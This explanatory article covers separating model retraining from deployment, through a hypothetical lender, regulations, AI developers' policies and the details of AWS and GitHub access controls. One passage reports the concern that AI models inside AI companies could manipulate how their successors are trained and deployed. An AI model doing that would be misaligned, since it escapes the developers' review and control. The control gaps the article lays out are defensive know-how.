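# Separation of duties between model retraining and deployment

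## Training, deployment and the unreviewed change

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single person or account can complete it. *Separation of Duty (SOD)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of payroll, where the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare one. Organisations that run machine-learning models apply the same idea by letting one set of accounts train a model and another deploy it. The aim is to prevent unreviewed changes, meaning changes to a live system's behaviour that nobody has examined and approved except their author, who may be a person or an automated process.

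A machine-learning model is a program that gets most of its behaviour from examples. Training sets its weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. A simple credit scorecard may have a few dozen weights, while a large language model has billions. Retraining, which includes fine-tuning, produces a new version of the model by training it further on new data or with new settings. Deployment means using a particular version to answer real requests. A new version affects nobody until a person or an automated process deploys it, so the natural time to review it is between training and deployment.

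### A loan model's month

An imaginary online lender uses a model to predict from each application how likely the applicant is to default, and it refuses anyone whose probability is above a cut-off. The lender retrains the model every month because borrowers and the economy change.

Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025), in *PDx*, simulated something very close to this on three sets of historical loans. Without updates, the models' AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks defaulters above people who repay, fell by 4, 7 and 16 per cent after deployment. Monthly updating recovered some of that loss. On the peer-to-peer loans, the updated model scored 0.701 in the twelfth month against 0.679 for the frozen one, a real but modest gain. Monthly updates are unusually frequent, since credit models typically stay unchanged for nearly a year, though Upstart's *Letter to Shareholders* for 2025 describes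 an AI lender that updates its model throughout the year.

*When to Retrain* (2026) describes teams that retrain every night, when a dashboard alarm fires, or when somebody notices a problem, with a fixed schedule as the common default. At the imaginary lender, a scheduled job starts retraining on the first of the month. To do so it signs in with an account, which is any identity that a computer system recognises, whether it belongs to a person, a program or an AI agent. An account that a program uses, with no person signing in, is a service account. An account's roles, which are named bundles of permissions, determine what it may do. One role might let an account read loan records and start training runs, while another might let it change which model version scores applicants.

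The job first selects data, following rules that a person wrote earlier. *Continuous Deep Learning* (Baltensperger, Salza and Gall, 2022) describes a workflow in which that person is a data engineer, who collects, cleans and versions the data. A loan can't be used for training until the borrower has had time to default, so a lender that counts defaults over twelve months always trains on loans at least a year old. Someone must also choose whether to keep every old loan as new ones arrive or to drop the oldest. Amed and colleagues tried both, and each produced the best model in some months.

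The next step is the training run, which a data scientist designed but the service account carries out in a routine month. It produces a candidate version, often called a challenger, which is evaluated on recent loans against the current version, the champion. In the algorithm of Amed and colleagues, a single comparison of scores determines whether the challenger replaces the champion. Their description of the surrounding procedure includes human oversight.

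The job then records the candidate in a model registry, a catalogue that shows where each model version came from and whether it has been approved. Baltensperger and colleagues would store the source code, settings, creator, date and software dependencies there along with the weights. *ChequeMark* (2026), a paper on a bank-fraud model, proposes giving each entry a status of production, retired or shadow. Shadow usually means that the version scores live cases but nobody acts on the scores.

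An approval gate should keep a registered model version from going live until someone authorised approves it. Baltensperger and colleagues give the decision to a "model validator", who compares the candidate with earlier models and can send it back. Other designs are looser. In *ChequeMark*, stakeholders give their approval before retraining begins, so they cannot have seen the new model. *AI-BAAM* (2025), which describes credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, states that a retrained model that beats the current one is registered and deployed automatically, but a paragraph later it has bank officers reviewing and promoting challenger models. It does not make clear whether a new model could reach applicants before an officer had looked at it. Microsoft's reference design for machine learning on the Azure cloud allows registration to trigger promotion automatically, or promotion to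 wait for "gated human-in-the-loop approval".

A DevOps engineer (someone who runs the systems for releasing software) or another automated pipeline deploys the model. Gupta and Galinkin (2020), in *Green Lighting ML*, observed that the engineers who deploy models are often "not privy to the details of the model", so the person releasing a model may be the one who knows least about it. A careful lender first sends a few per cent of applications to the new version and watches the results, a practice known as a canary release. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes a two-stage trial of this kind for every retrained model, with a return to the previous version, called rollback, if the model fails. Rollback is also a deployment, so whoever can roll back has some say over which model is live.

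### Reviewing code and reviewing weights

When a programmer edits the lender's application form, a colleague can compare the changed lines with the old ones and work out which parts of the system they affect. The colleague can't review a retrained model this way. The code may be identical to last month's while every weight has changed, and the registry holds what Baltensperger and colleagues call "the trained weights in binary format".

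Logistic regression is an exception because it attaches one coefficient to each named feature. The best model in *AI-BAAM* is a logistic regression, so a credit officer could read its coefficients and ask why business age suddenly counts for less. But the models that did best in the loan data of Amed and colleagues were ensembles of decision trees, and nobody reviews those, or neural networks, by reading them.

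So the reviewer tests the model, and the usual test scores hide a good deal. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, study the share of cases on which an old and a new version disagree, which researchers call churn:

C(A, B) = (number of cases where A and B give different answers) / (number of cases)

If the old model is right 90 per cent of the time and the new one 91 per cent, churn can be as low as 1 per cent, when the new model only corrects a few of the old one's errors. With the same accuracy figures, churn can also be as high as 19 per cent, when the new model fixes all of the old errors (10 per cent of cases) and makes new ones on other cases (9 per cent).

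Measured churn was well below the worst case but not trivial. Watson-Daniels and colleagues used records of 30,000 credit customers to compare a small neural network trained on 95 per cent of the data with one trained on all of it. About 2.9 per cent of predictions flipped. Going from half the data to all of it flipped 5 per cent, and overall performance barely changed in either comparison. At the 2.9 per cent rate, a lender with 10,000 applicants a month would give 290 of them a different answer, refusing some whom last month's model would have approved. The rate depends on the data. On a much larger set of mortgage records, the small update flipped only 0.7 per cent.

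Some of this movement comes from the random choices that training usually involves, not from new data. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) reports that individual risk estimates vary more across repeated trainings of a neural network than of a logistic regression. It also found that the flipped decisions clustered near the cut-off, which is somewhat reassuring because those were close calls anyway. *zScore-N* (2026), which covers a model that scores cryptocurrency wallets, describes a scheduled retrain as returning an equivalent model because independently started training runs agree to within a sixth of a point. That is good evidence about the effect of random starts, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the data have changed or something is wrong with them.

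Small changes in training data can substantially change a model. In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022), removing one influential training example altered the structure of the trees. *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) examined the advice a lender might give rejected applicants on how to qualify. Deleting as few as five training points and refitting even a linear model, whose coefficients are readable, invalidated up to 95 per cent of that advice. The experimenters chose those points for the damage their removal would do, so an ordinary monthly refresh should not have this effect, but someone who wanted to do damage could choose them too. New data can also have uneven effects when it improves a model. When Upstart added outside loans to its training data in late 2025, accuracy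 rose everywhere, but by more than 100 times as much on loans it had not previously won.

To trace a changed decision back to the data behind it, a reviewer could retrain the model without each example in turn. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that hardly anyone does this because a data set of n examples needs n + 1 trainings, and random variation between runs then blurs the answer. Tools that explain single decisions need less computation but must be used with care. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) applied LIME, a popular one, to a credit-risk model and got inconsistent explanations when the tool's settings were poor. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) describes a more promising method, which trains one extra model on a resampled copy of the data and checks where the two models disagree. On eight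 chemistry data sets, those disagreements predicted which answers would flip on retraining better than a single model's own confidence did. The method would probably work for loans, though credit data differ from chemistry data.

In practice, the approver of a retrained model reviews the training data, the training recipe and how the test scores compare, rather than the weights themselves. At a careful lender, the approver also checks which applicants would now get a different decision.

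### Two rights in one account

In the lender's monthly process, the two most important permissions are the right to produce a new model version and the right to make it live. An account with both has overlapping permissions, which means it can complete alone a task that was meant to require two parties.

NIST distinguishes static from dynamic ways of preventing this. Under a static rule, the lender declares the trainer and deployer roles to be in conflict, and no account may ever hold both. A dynamic rule applies when the roles are used. Its classic form is the two-person rule, in which any authorised user may take the first step and any other authorised user may take the next. Two data scientists could then each hold both roles, but neither could release a model without the other.

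Separation of duties differs from least privilege, though people often confuse the two. Least privilege means that an account has, as CertMike's *Least Privilege and Separation of Duties* puts it, "the bare minimum access" it needs. The service account for the lender's monthly job reads loan records, starts training, writes to the registry and updates the live model. The monthly refresh needs all four permissions, so the account satisfies least privilege. But it violates separation of duties because it can take a model from raw data to live lending decisions without anyone else's involvement.

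In Microsoft's reference design, data scientists have read-only roles in production, even though the same document lists deployment among their duties. The automated release process has Owner, the broadest of the standard roles, over the machine-learning workspace in both development and production. An administrator could replace Owner with a narrower role, which would be closer to least privilege, and still leave one process able to both train and deploy models. To separate the two duties, the lender has to divide the work differently, for instance by assigning training and deployment to two service accounts and requiring approval between them.

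The split is meant to address three dangers, one of which is the honest mistake. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* describes how corrupted data from an upstream system can look like a real change in the world, so that retraining fits the model to the corruption. If a payments feed broke and marked repaid loans as unpaid, the lender's retraining job would train the model to predict that good customers default.

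Another risk is a rogue insider, such as a data scientist who wants a friend's applications to pass. The US government's security controls, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, describe separation of duties as a way to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". Collusion means two or more parties cooperating to defeat a control that assumes they act independently. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* makes the same argument, that a would-be fraudster has to find an accomplice. A stolen login is also a risk, because a thief who obtains an account's password or key gets that account's rights. The account that runs the lender's monthly job has all the rights needed to retrain and deploy the model.

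### Changes that involve no retraining

A model's weights are only one of the things that determine who gets a loan. If the lender lowers its cut-off from a 20 per cent chance of default to 15 per cent, it refuses more people with the same model. *AI-BAAM* runs two scoring models side by side and adopts whichever rating is riskier. Removing that rule would change outcomes without changing either model. Systems built on language models also depend on their filters and on the prompt, the standing written instructions that the model receives with each request. A change to the prompt is how xAI's chatbot Grok went wrong in 2025.

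An outside supplier can change how a score is calculated without its customers knowing. *zScore-N* describes replacing the formula behind a score with a trained model while everything visible to the companies that use the score stays the same, so they do not need to redeploy anything. A lender that buys such a score could have a strict approval gate for its own models and never learn that there was a change to approve.

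A live model's outputs can also shift because its inputs change. In the third quarter of 2025, Upstart's model tightened credit, and the share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9 to 20.6 per cent, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). Upstart's chief executive said the model had been "overreacting". The company blamed economic signals, the model's design and sampling variance, and did not mention a retraining.

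## Why organisations separate the two rights: laws, standards and company policies

Accountants separated duties long before machine learning existed. Under an old bookkeeping rule, the person who enters a payment should not also approve it, because an employee who does both can invent a supplier, pay it and leave the books looking normal. US law gave this rule force in stages. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 required listed companies to keep accounting controls so that transactions go ahead only with management's authorisation. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers to assess their companies' controls over financial reporting every year, and the outside auditors of larger companies to give an opinion on those controls.

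Neither act specifies who may do what. Most companies take those details from a framework by COSO, a committee of accounting bodies. Under the framework, managers separate incompatible duties or, where that is impractical, use another control that serves the same purpose.

By 2002, software was making many accounting entries. A programmer who could change a live billing program could inflate revenue without touching the ledger, so the US auditing standard on internal control also covers program changes and access to programs. Auditors commonly ask whether developers can deploy their own code, which is very close to asking whether the people who retrain a model can also deploy it.

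The accounting reason for separating duties applies only partly to models. A bank's estimate of future loan losses goes into its accounts, so auditors have reason to check changes to the model behind that estimate. But if a bad retrain makes the imaginary lender's approval model turn away good applicants, the books still correctly record every loan the lender made, and a financial audit could miss the problem.

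### Security standards for ordinary software

The most detailed rules come from computer security. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls that US federal agencies must draw on. For most other organisations it is advisory unless a contract requires it. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, groups the controls into baselines for systems whose failure would cause low, moderate or high harm. Five entries in the catalogue are relevant to retraining and deployment.

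| Control | What the organisation must do | In the moderate baseline? | Does it need two people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Identify the duties that need separating and set access rights to match | Yes | Yes, for the duties the organisation picks |
| AC-6, least privilege | Allow people and programs only the access their tasks need | Yes | No |
| CM-3, configuration change control | Review proposed changes, approve or reject them, and keep records | Yes | It needs an approval, but does not expressly require the approver to be someone else |
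| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Define and enforce who can change the system | Yes | No |
| CM-5(4), dual authorisation | Have two authorised people approve chosen kinds of change before anyone makes them | No | Yes |

AC-5 lets each agency decide which duties to separate. An agency could document that payroll duties need separating and that model training and deployment do not, and still comply. Dual authorisation is the closest control to an approval gate that one person can't pass alone, but NIST left it out of all three baselines, so adopting it is optional.

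The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, includes the control "Conflicting duties and conflicting areas of responsibility shall be segregated". ("Segregation" and "separation" of duties mean the same thing.) Other controls call for separate development, test and production environments and for a change-management procedure. Certification is voluntary, though customers often insist on it. Organisations decide for themselves which duties conflict, and they may leave out a control if they can justify it. The newer ISO/IEC 42001, for managing AI systems, requires a documented deployment plan and a check that a system meets its requirements before release, but none of its listed controls is devoted to separation of duties.

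The payment-card standard, PCI DSS, binds merchants and processors mostly through their contracts with banks and card companies. It requires them to separate roles between production and pre-production environments so that "only reviewed and approved changes are deployed". It also has the clearest two-party rule of the general security standards. When custom code is reviewed by hand, someone other than the author must review it, and management must approve it before release.

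PCI DSS allows one person on a small team to hold both roles if other procedures provide accountability, such as using separate accounts for development and production. Separate accounts would prevent some accidents and make the logs easier to follow, but nobody else would review the change.

A fraud model that runs in the same environment as a merchant's card data would come under these change rules. The code-review rule would protect it less, since retraining can change the model without changing the code. An organisation that wants its existing controls to cover retraining has to include model versions, training data and settings in its definition of a change.

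### NIST's overlay for AI

NIST has started some of that rewriting. It is preparing several overlays for AI, each a set of SP 800-53 controls adapted to a particular kind of system. The first covers predictive AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives credit underwriting as an example, so this overlay is meant for organisations like the imaginary lender.

The workshop outline that NIST (2026) issued in January works through two cases, predicting when machines will fail and screening job candidates. In both, the organisation keeps updating the model, and in the second it does so after each successful or unsuccessful hire. Under AC-6, NIST suggests that training pipelines, inference services (the programs that run the live model) and monitoring programs each have a unique identity. It also suggests restricting service accounts to particular data sets, model files and computing resources.

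This is good advice, but it doesn't separate retraining from deployment, because that separation depends on which account can replace the live model. The lender could give its training pipeline and its live scoring service different accounts, as NIST suggests, and still let the training account choose which model the scoring service loads.

Two other passages come closer to an approval gate. In one, NIST warns that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior" and says the analysis done before a change should also cover data pipelines and model behaviour. In the other, it does not expect organisations to deploy models that miss their own quality metrics. An automated test could meet this expectation with no person involved.

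The outline lists CM-3 and CM-5 as candidates for the finished overlay, but not AC-5. This omission matters less because NIST assumes that the organisation has already put the moderate baseline in place, which includes AC-5. But the baseline also includes AC-6, and NIST still wrote AI-specific guidance for it. For now, an organisation inherits a general requirement to separate conflicting duties but gets no advice on whether training and deployment conflict. NIST describes the list as incomplete, so it may still add AC-5.

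NIST is behind schedule on the overlay. In January it planned to publish a full draft for comment by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), the project's page as updated on 20 October, still offers only the January outline for download. The update renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS because an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST plans to finish the series in 2027. Even then, organisations will tailor the overlay "on an as-needed basis".

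### Independent validation in banks

Bank supervisors addressed models well before the security agencies did. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for models to be validated by people who were not responsible for developing or using them and had no stake in the result. Validation here means checking a model's design, data and results to judge whether it is fit for use. Developers could do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically.

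The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of 17 April, rescinded SR 11-7 and the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The OCC issued the replacement jointly with the other two federal bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who have enough standing to get a model changed. Those experts still need "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the guidance also mentions conflicts of interest between development and validation groups. But it makes the quality of validation depend on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure", which gives a bank more freedom to put developers and validators in the same department. The 2011 guidance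 had already acknowledged that a separate department does not guarantee a good review, although an examiner could easily check whether a bank had one.

The guidance also has less regulatory force. It contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. SR 11-7 was guidance too, but Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied on it heavily.

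For a model that changes every month, the timing of validation is probably the bigger problem. Validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", though an urgent business need can justify using the model earlier, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. After that, how often a bank validates the model depends partly on the "frequency and scope of model changes". A bank could reasonably read this as permission to validate the retraining procedure once, monitor the results, and deploy each month's version without a fresh review.

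The definition of a model also leaves a gap, because it excludes deterministic rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. A bank could treat an override, such as "always use the riskier of the two ratings", as a separate rule and change it outside this process.

Independent validation and separated access rights also solve different problems. A validator may conclude that a model is unsound while a developer's account can still deploy it. Banks that want the validator's decision enforced also need access controls that prevent developers from deploying a rejected model.

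The April guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI, which include language models and systems that take actions on their own. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a framework for examiners that applies mainly to these kinds of AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that uses with more serious consequences "may warrant" more independent validation and more direct human oversight. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that a bank may support its governance with "approval authority at meaningful lifecycle gates", which sounds much like an approval gate between training and deployment, and that the bank may adjust how independent its checks are to how fast a model changes. The law firm stresses that none of this creates an obligation for banks.

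The framework's "human-in-the-loop" control refers to a person approving an output or action, rather than a retrained model, before anyone uses it. A loan officer who signs off each refusal could catch an odd decision but might not know that the previous night's retraining had caused it.

European supervisors are firmer, at least with large banks. Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks that use their own models to calculate capital to validate models independently. The EU's capital rules go further. They legally require a bank that calculates its capital from its own credit-rating systems to get its supervisor's permission before making a material change to one, so the second party is outside the bank. Smaller changes require only notification, so whether a routine refresh needs permission depends on how the rules classify it.

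### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a significantly changed medical device. A manufacturer that retrains a device's model every month could have to repeat that process each time. To address this, Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device in December 2022.

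FDA guidance from 2024 recommends that such a plan describe the modifications the manufacturer intends to make, set out a protocol for making them, and assess their risks and benefits. For a retrained model, the protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and send out the update. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that stay within it without a new submission, but must record them in its quality system. An update outside the plan may need a new authorisation.

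The manufacturer and the regulator therefore both review the method of change, but only the manufacturer then reviews each new version. This suits an update whose risks the FDA could foresee. It protects less well against an upstream data error like the one described for the loan model, if the corrupted version passes the protocol's tests.

Until February 2026, FDA regulations required manufacturers to include in each internal design review someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. The FDA then replaced those regulations with ones based on an international standard, ISO 13485, which requires design changes to be reviewed and approved, and relevant specialists to participate, but does not expressly require such a reviewer. Many manufacturers will presumably keep the practice, but the FDA, like the US bank supervisors, now relies less on an explicit rule about who reviews.

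The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to planned changes. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance, or one that alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

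A lender that described its monthly retraining in the original conformity assessment could therefore probably continue retraining without a new assessment. It would still need a quality-management system with procedures for handling changes. For credit scoring, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. The Act requires a documented review, but the company that made the change may carry it out.

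The Act contains one two-person rule. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule covers only the system's output, and the Act has no comparable rule on who may install a new version of the model.

The Act's original timetable applied the high-risk duties to credit scoring from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

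### What AI developers have promised

Developers of the largest models face few binding rules on who may change those models. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, comes closest. It requires the biggest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, including by insiders, but it lets each company choose the method. A developer must also publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, but the law does not require a second person to approve the deployment.

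Anthropic has published more detail than most companies. Its page on the history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) describes security plans from October 2024 that included "multi-party authorization and mandatory code review on production code". The plans were meant to replace permanent, highly privileged access to model weights with temporary access, granted after staff justified the request and another employee approved it. The company called these descriptions non-binding. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protections called ASL-3. It listed more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights and tighter change management.

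These measures mainly protect weights from theft, rather than from unreviewed changes. Under the same 2024 plans, researchers would work through tools that give them no direct access to weights. A researcher might use such a tool to start a training run, and so produce new weights, without triggering the two-party rule for reading weights. Other controls determine whether a second person must approve the run or the release.

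A further limit is that Anthropic amended its policy in May 2025 so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Two-party authorisation may well slow a dishonest employee anyway, but the company did not claim that the standard would stop a capable one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers make a strong case that even insiders with the most access could not do much to cause a catastrophe. The case would have to account for "unauthorized modification of models", and the controls would apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". This standard is more demanding than anything in the bank guidance, but it is a recommendation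 for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

The company's own plan relies more on detection. It intends to log all critical AI-development activities and use AI to search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders, and training that departs from its published principles. This could quickly expose retraining that had not been reviewed, but would not prevent it.

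Anthropic counts AI systems among the insiders. It warns in the policy that models in wide use within AI companies could manipulate how their successors "are trained and deployed", and recommends internal compartments, restrictions and code review to limit their opportunity to do so. An AI agent whose account could both start a training run and release the result would have that opportunity, and hold the same overlapping permissions as the lender's monthly job.

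Other developers also say more about access than about release. In a 2024 description of its research infrastructure, OpenAI wrote that merging code into the branch it deploys from requires multiple approvals. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2024, defined a security level at which nobody outside the core research team could access raw model weights on their own, with exceptions for business need. That restriction did not cover the core team, who would be best placed to alter a model.

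Anthropic and OpenAI have written different rules for who decides to release a model. Under Anthropic's policy from October 2024 until February 2026, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer received the key safety findings and decided on deployment. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Both policies concern major releases and severe risks, and neither clearly covers a small fine-tune. Neither bars the person who trained a model from deploying it.

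Published policies are evidence of what a company or regulator expects, but practice can differ. Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy found several lapses, including evaluations that finished three days late and some that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, and it deserves some credit for reporting the lapses. A Sarbanes-Oxley auditor checks practice by sampling the year's program changes and looking for the approvals, but outsiders can't do that for most of the access rules AI developers have published.

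## How the separation is built into platforms and pipelines

Organisations keep retraining and deployment apart mainly through five mechanisms. They train and run models in separate environments, tie roles to the stages of a model registry, require approval from someone other than the requester, allow only an automated pipeline to deploy models, and check signatures on model files before loading them. Each mechanism has gaps, so a careful organisation combines several.

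### Separate environments

An environment is a set of computers, storage and permissions that an organisation manages as a unit. The imaginary lender could let its data scientists do almost anything in a development environment but give them read-only access to production, where the live model scores applicants.

*Access Governance Blueprint for AI Landing Zone* (Shukla, 2025) proposes three environments for organisations that use Microsoft's Azure cloud. Data scientists and engineers experiment freely in the development environment. Data scientists have fewer rights in the testing environment. In production, people can monitor systems but not change them, because an automated pipeline makes the changes.

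The cloud platform enforces the separation by checking an account's permissions each time the account attempts an action. The organisation still has to trust the administrators who assign those permissions and the few people with broad rights everywhere. In Shukla's plan, the subscription owner, who is responsible for the whole platform, has the most powerful role in all three environments.

Clerical errors can also defeat the separation. One of Shukla's tables assigns the same production group to machine-learning engineers, who should have read-only access, and to operators, who can also trigger jobs. An organisation that copied the table would give both the same rights.

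Models still have to move from development to production. AWS's *Build a cross-account MLOps workflow using the Amazon SageMaker model registry* recommends spreading production pipelines over several AWS accounts to isolate resources and contain security threats. An account on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is a container for cloud resources, not a user login. AWS's guidance on sharing one registry among accounts gives the development side permission to create, read and update model versions. Updating a version can include changing its approval status, so the lender would need a further rule about which statuses the development side may set.

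HKU SPACE's *Govern models with MLflow and Amazon SageMaker AI Model Registry sync*, a repost of an AWS guide, describes a setup in which a model owner on the development side approves each model before it moves to a central registry. The lender would probably also want someone on the production side to approve it, since the model owner may work closely with the people who trained it.

### Roles tied to registry stages

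In November 2024, AWS added lifecycle stages to the model registry in Amazon SageMaker, its machine-learning platform. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Registry now supports defining machine learning model lifecycle stages* (2024) presents them as a way to ensure that only approved models reach production. Each model version has a stage, such as Development or Production, and a status within that stage, such as PendingApproval or Approved. An administrator decides which roles can set each combination of stage and status.

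AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples* gives policies for three roles.

| Role | Labels the role may set | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Development: Approved; QA: PendingApproval | Finish development and request a quality check |
| Quality specialist | QA: Approved or Rejected; Production: PendingApproval | Decide on quality and request production |
| Lead engineer | Production: Approved or Rejected; Development: PendingApproval | Decide on production or send the version back |

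At the lender, a data scientist would mark the new version as approved for development and request quality assurance. A quality specialist would test it, approve it for that stage and request production. The lead engineer would then decide whether to approve it for production.

One condition in the lead engineer's policy allows that role to update a model version if the request sets the stage to Production and the status to Approved. The other two roles don't have this permission, so AWS blocks the request if it comes from a data scientist.

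Administrators can't use the sample policies as written. The middle stage is "QA" in the explanation but "Staging" in the code, and the conditions require an exact text match, so a request labeled "QA" would fail. The code is also missing commas and has a misplaced colon.

A more serious problem is that the conditions test only the label a request would write, not the label the version already has, so nothing forces a version through the stages in order. The lead engineer could approve for production a version that the quality specialist had never seen. A data scientist could relabel a version approved for production as a development version. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker* also lists conditions on a version's current stage and status. With those, the administrator could let the quality specialist request production only for versions that have passed QA,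 and let the lead engineer approve only versions with a pending request.

SageMaker also has an older approval field, separate from the stages, whose values are PendingManualApproval, Approved and Rejected. The same permission covers changes to both, but the sample policies put conditions only on the stages. They appear to let a data scientist set the stage to Development, which is allowed, and the older field to Approved in the same request. An administrator can prevent this by adding a condition on the older field.

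Permissions from different policies also add up. On AWS, a narrow permission in one policy does not cancel a broader one in another unless the administrator writes an explicit denial. AWS offers a ready-made policy for customising models that includes permission to update model versions. If the lender's data scientists already had a policy like that, adding the staged policy might not restrict them.

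Other tools can also change a model's stage. In the setup HKU SPACE describes, when a data scientist changes a model's alias in MLflow, an open-source experiment tracker, the model's stage in SageMaker changes automatically. The same conditions can limit who does this, and an administrator can lock a group of models after approval so that MLflow can't update the group further.

The mechanism separates roles rather than people. If the administrator gives one employee all three roles, that employee can take a model version from development to production alone. SageMaker keeps a history of stage changes, so an auditor could discover this afterwards.

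### The label and the live endpoint

The stage policies govern only a label in the registry. SageMaker serves a live model through an endpoint, an address to which other programs send requests. To set one up, an account creates a model object that points to the model's files, then a configuration that names the model object, and finally an endpoint that uses the configuration. To replace a live model, the account points the existing endpoint at a new configuration.

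Each of these steps has its own permission, and AWS offers no condition that restricts any of them by stage or approval status. An account with all of these permissions could therefore deploy a version the lead engineer had rejected. For the staged approvals to be effective, the administrator has to withhold the endpoint permissions from the people and programs that train models.

The permissions to withhold include less obvious ones, such as permission to change how an endpoint divides requests among several models. If the lender were trying a new version on 5 per cent of applications, an account with that permission could send every application to it.

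The administrator can soften the restriction with tags, which are labels attached to cloud resources. Data scientists could then create test endpoints but not update any endpoint tagged as production. This works only if they don't have permission to change the tags.

AWS has one permission that connects the registry label to hosting. It covers the use of a registered version in training or hosting, and an administrator can make it depend on the version's current stage. The lender could use it to keep unapproved versions off its production endpoints. But an account can also bypass the registry and build a SageMaker model from files in storage, so the lender would have to control access to those files too.

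AWS's *MLOPS02-BP01 Establish ML roles and responsibilities* recommends separating duties in machine-learning teams and warns against overlapping responsibilities, but AWS's own examples don't always follow this advice. The sample policy for notebook users in AWS's *Permissions* lets one person create a model and deploy an endpoint, and AWS's *Persona reference* suggests the "Manage Models" permissions for both data scientists and operations staff. Some ready-made roles on Microsoft's and Google's clouds also combine the rights to create and deploy models. Such permissions are convenient in a development environment, where an endpoint serves no customers, but an administrator who reuses them in production removes the separation.

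Changing the registry label can also trigger a deployment. According to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*, changing the older approval field to Approved can start an automated release, and in AWS's project templates it does. The advantage is that the lead engineer can release a model without endpoint permissions, but everyone who can set the field to Approved can in effect deploy.

A script can also set a model's approval status, and AWS suggests code that does this based on the result of an evaluation. Someone who reads "Approved" in the registry would then need to check the history to find out whether a person or a program made the decision.

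### An approval that the requester cannot give

Another approach, a dynamic rule in NIST's terms, is to look at each request and prevent whoever made it from approving it.

GitHub, a service on which many companies store code and run automated jobs, has this kind of gate. If the job that deploys the lender's loan model names the production environment, GitHub pauses the job and notifies the reviewers. Once a reviewer approves, GitHub gives the job the environment's secrets, such as the key it needs to sign in to the production system.

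The gate is effective because it withholds the key from unreviewed jobs. A data scientist could avoid the review by removing the job's reference to the production environment, but the job would then run without the key. This works only if the lender doesn't keep a copy of the key somewhere the data scientist can reach. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* warns that jobs on an organisation's own machines don't run in an isolated container, so the key needs more protection there.

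GitHub's *Actions* (2023) explains that until October 2023, a listed reviewer could start a deployment and also approve it. Administrators can now prevent this, but they have to turn the setting on. They can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, and only one needs to approve. By default, administrators can also bypass the review, so the lender would need to change that setting as well.

GitHub compares the approver with the account that started the deployment, which may not belong to the person who trained the model. If Ana retrains a lender's loan model and Ben starts the deployment, Ana can approve it. Ben may have started it just because Ana asked him to, without checking the model. To prevent Ana from approving her own work, the lender would have to exclude everyone who works on the model from the list of reviewers.

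### Gates that block and gates that mark

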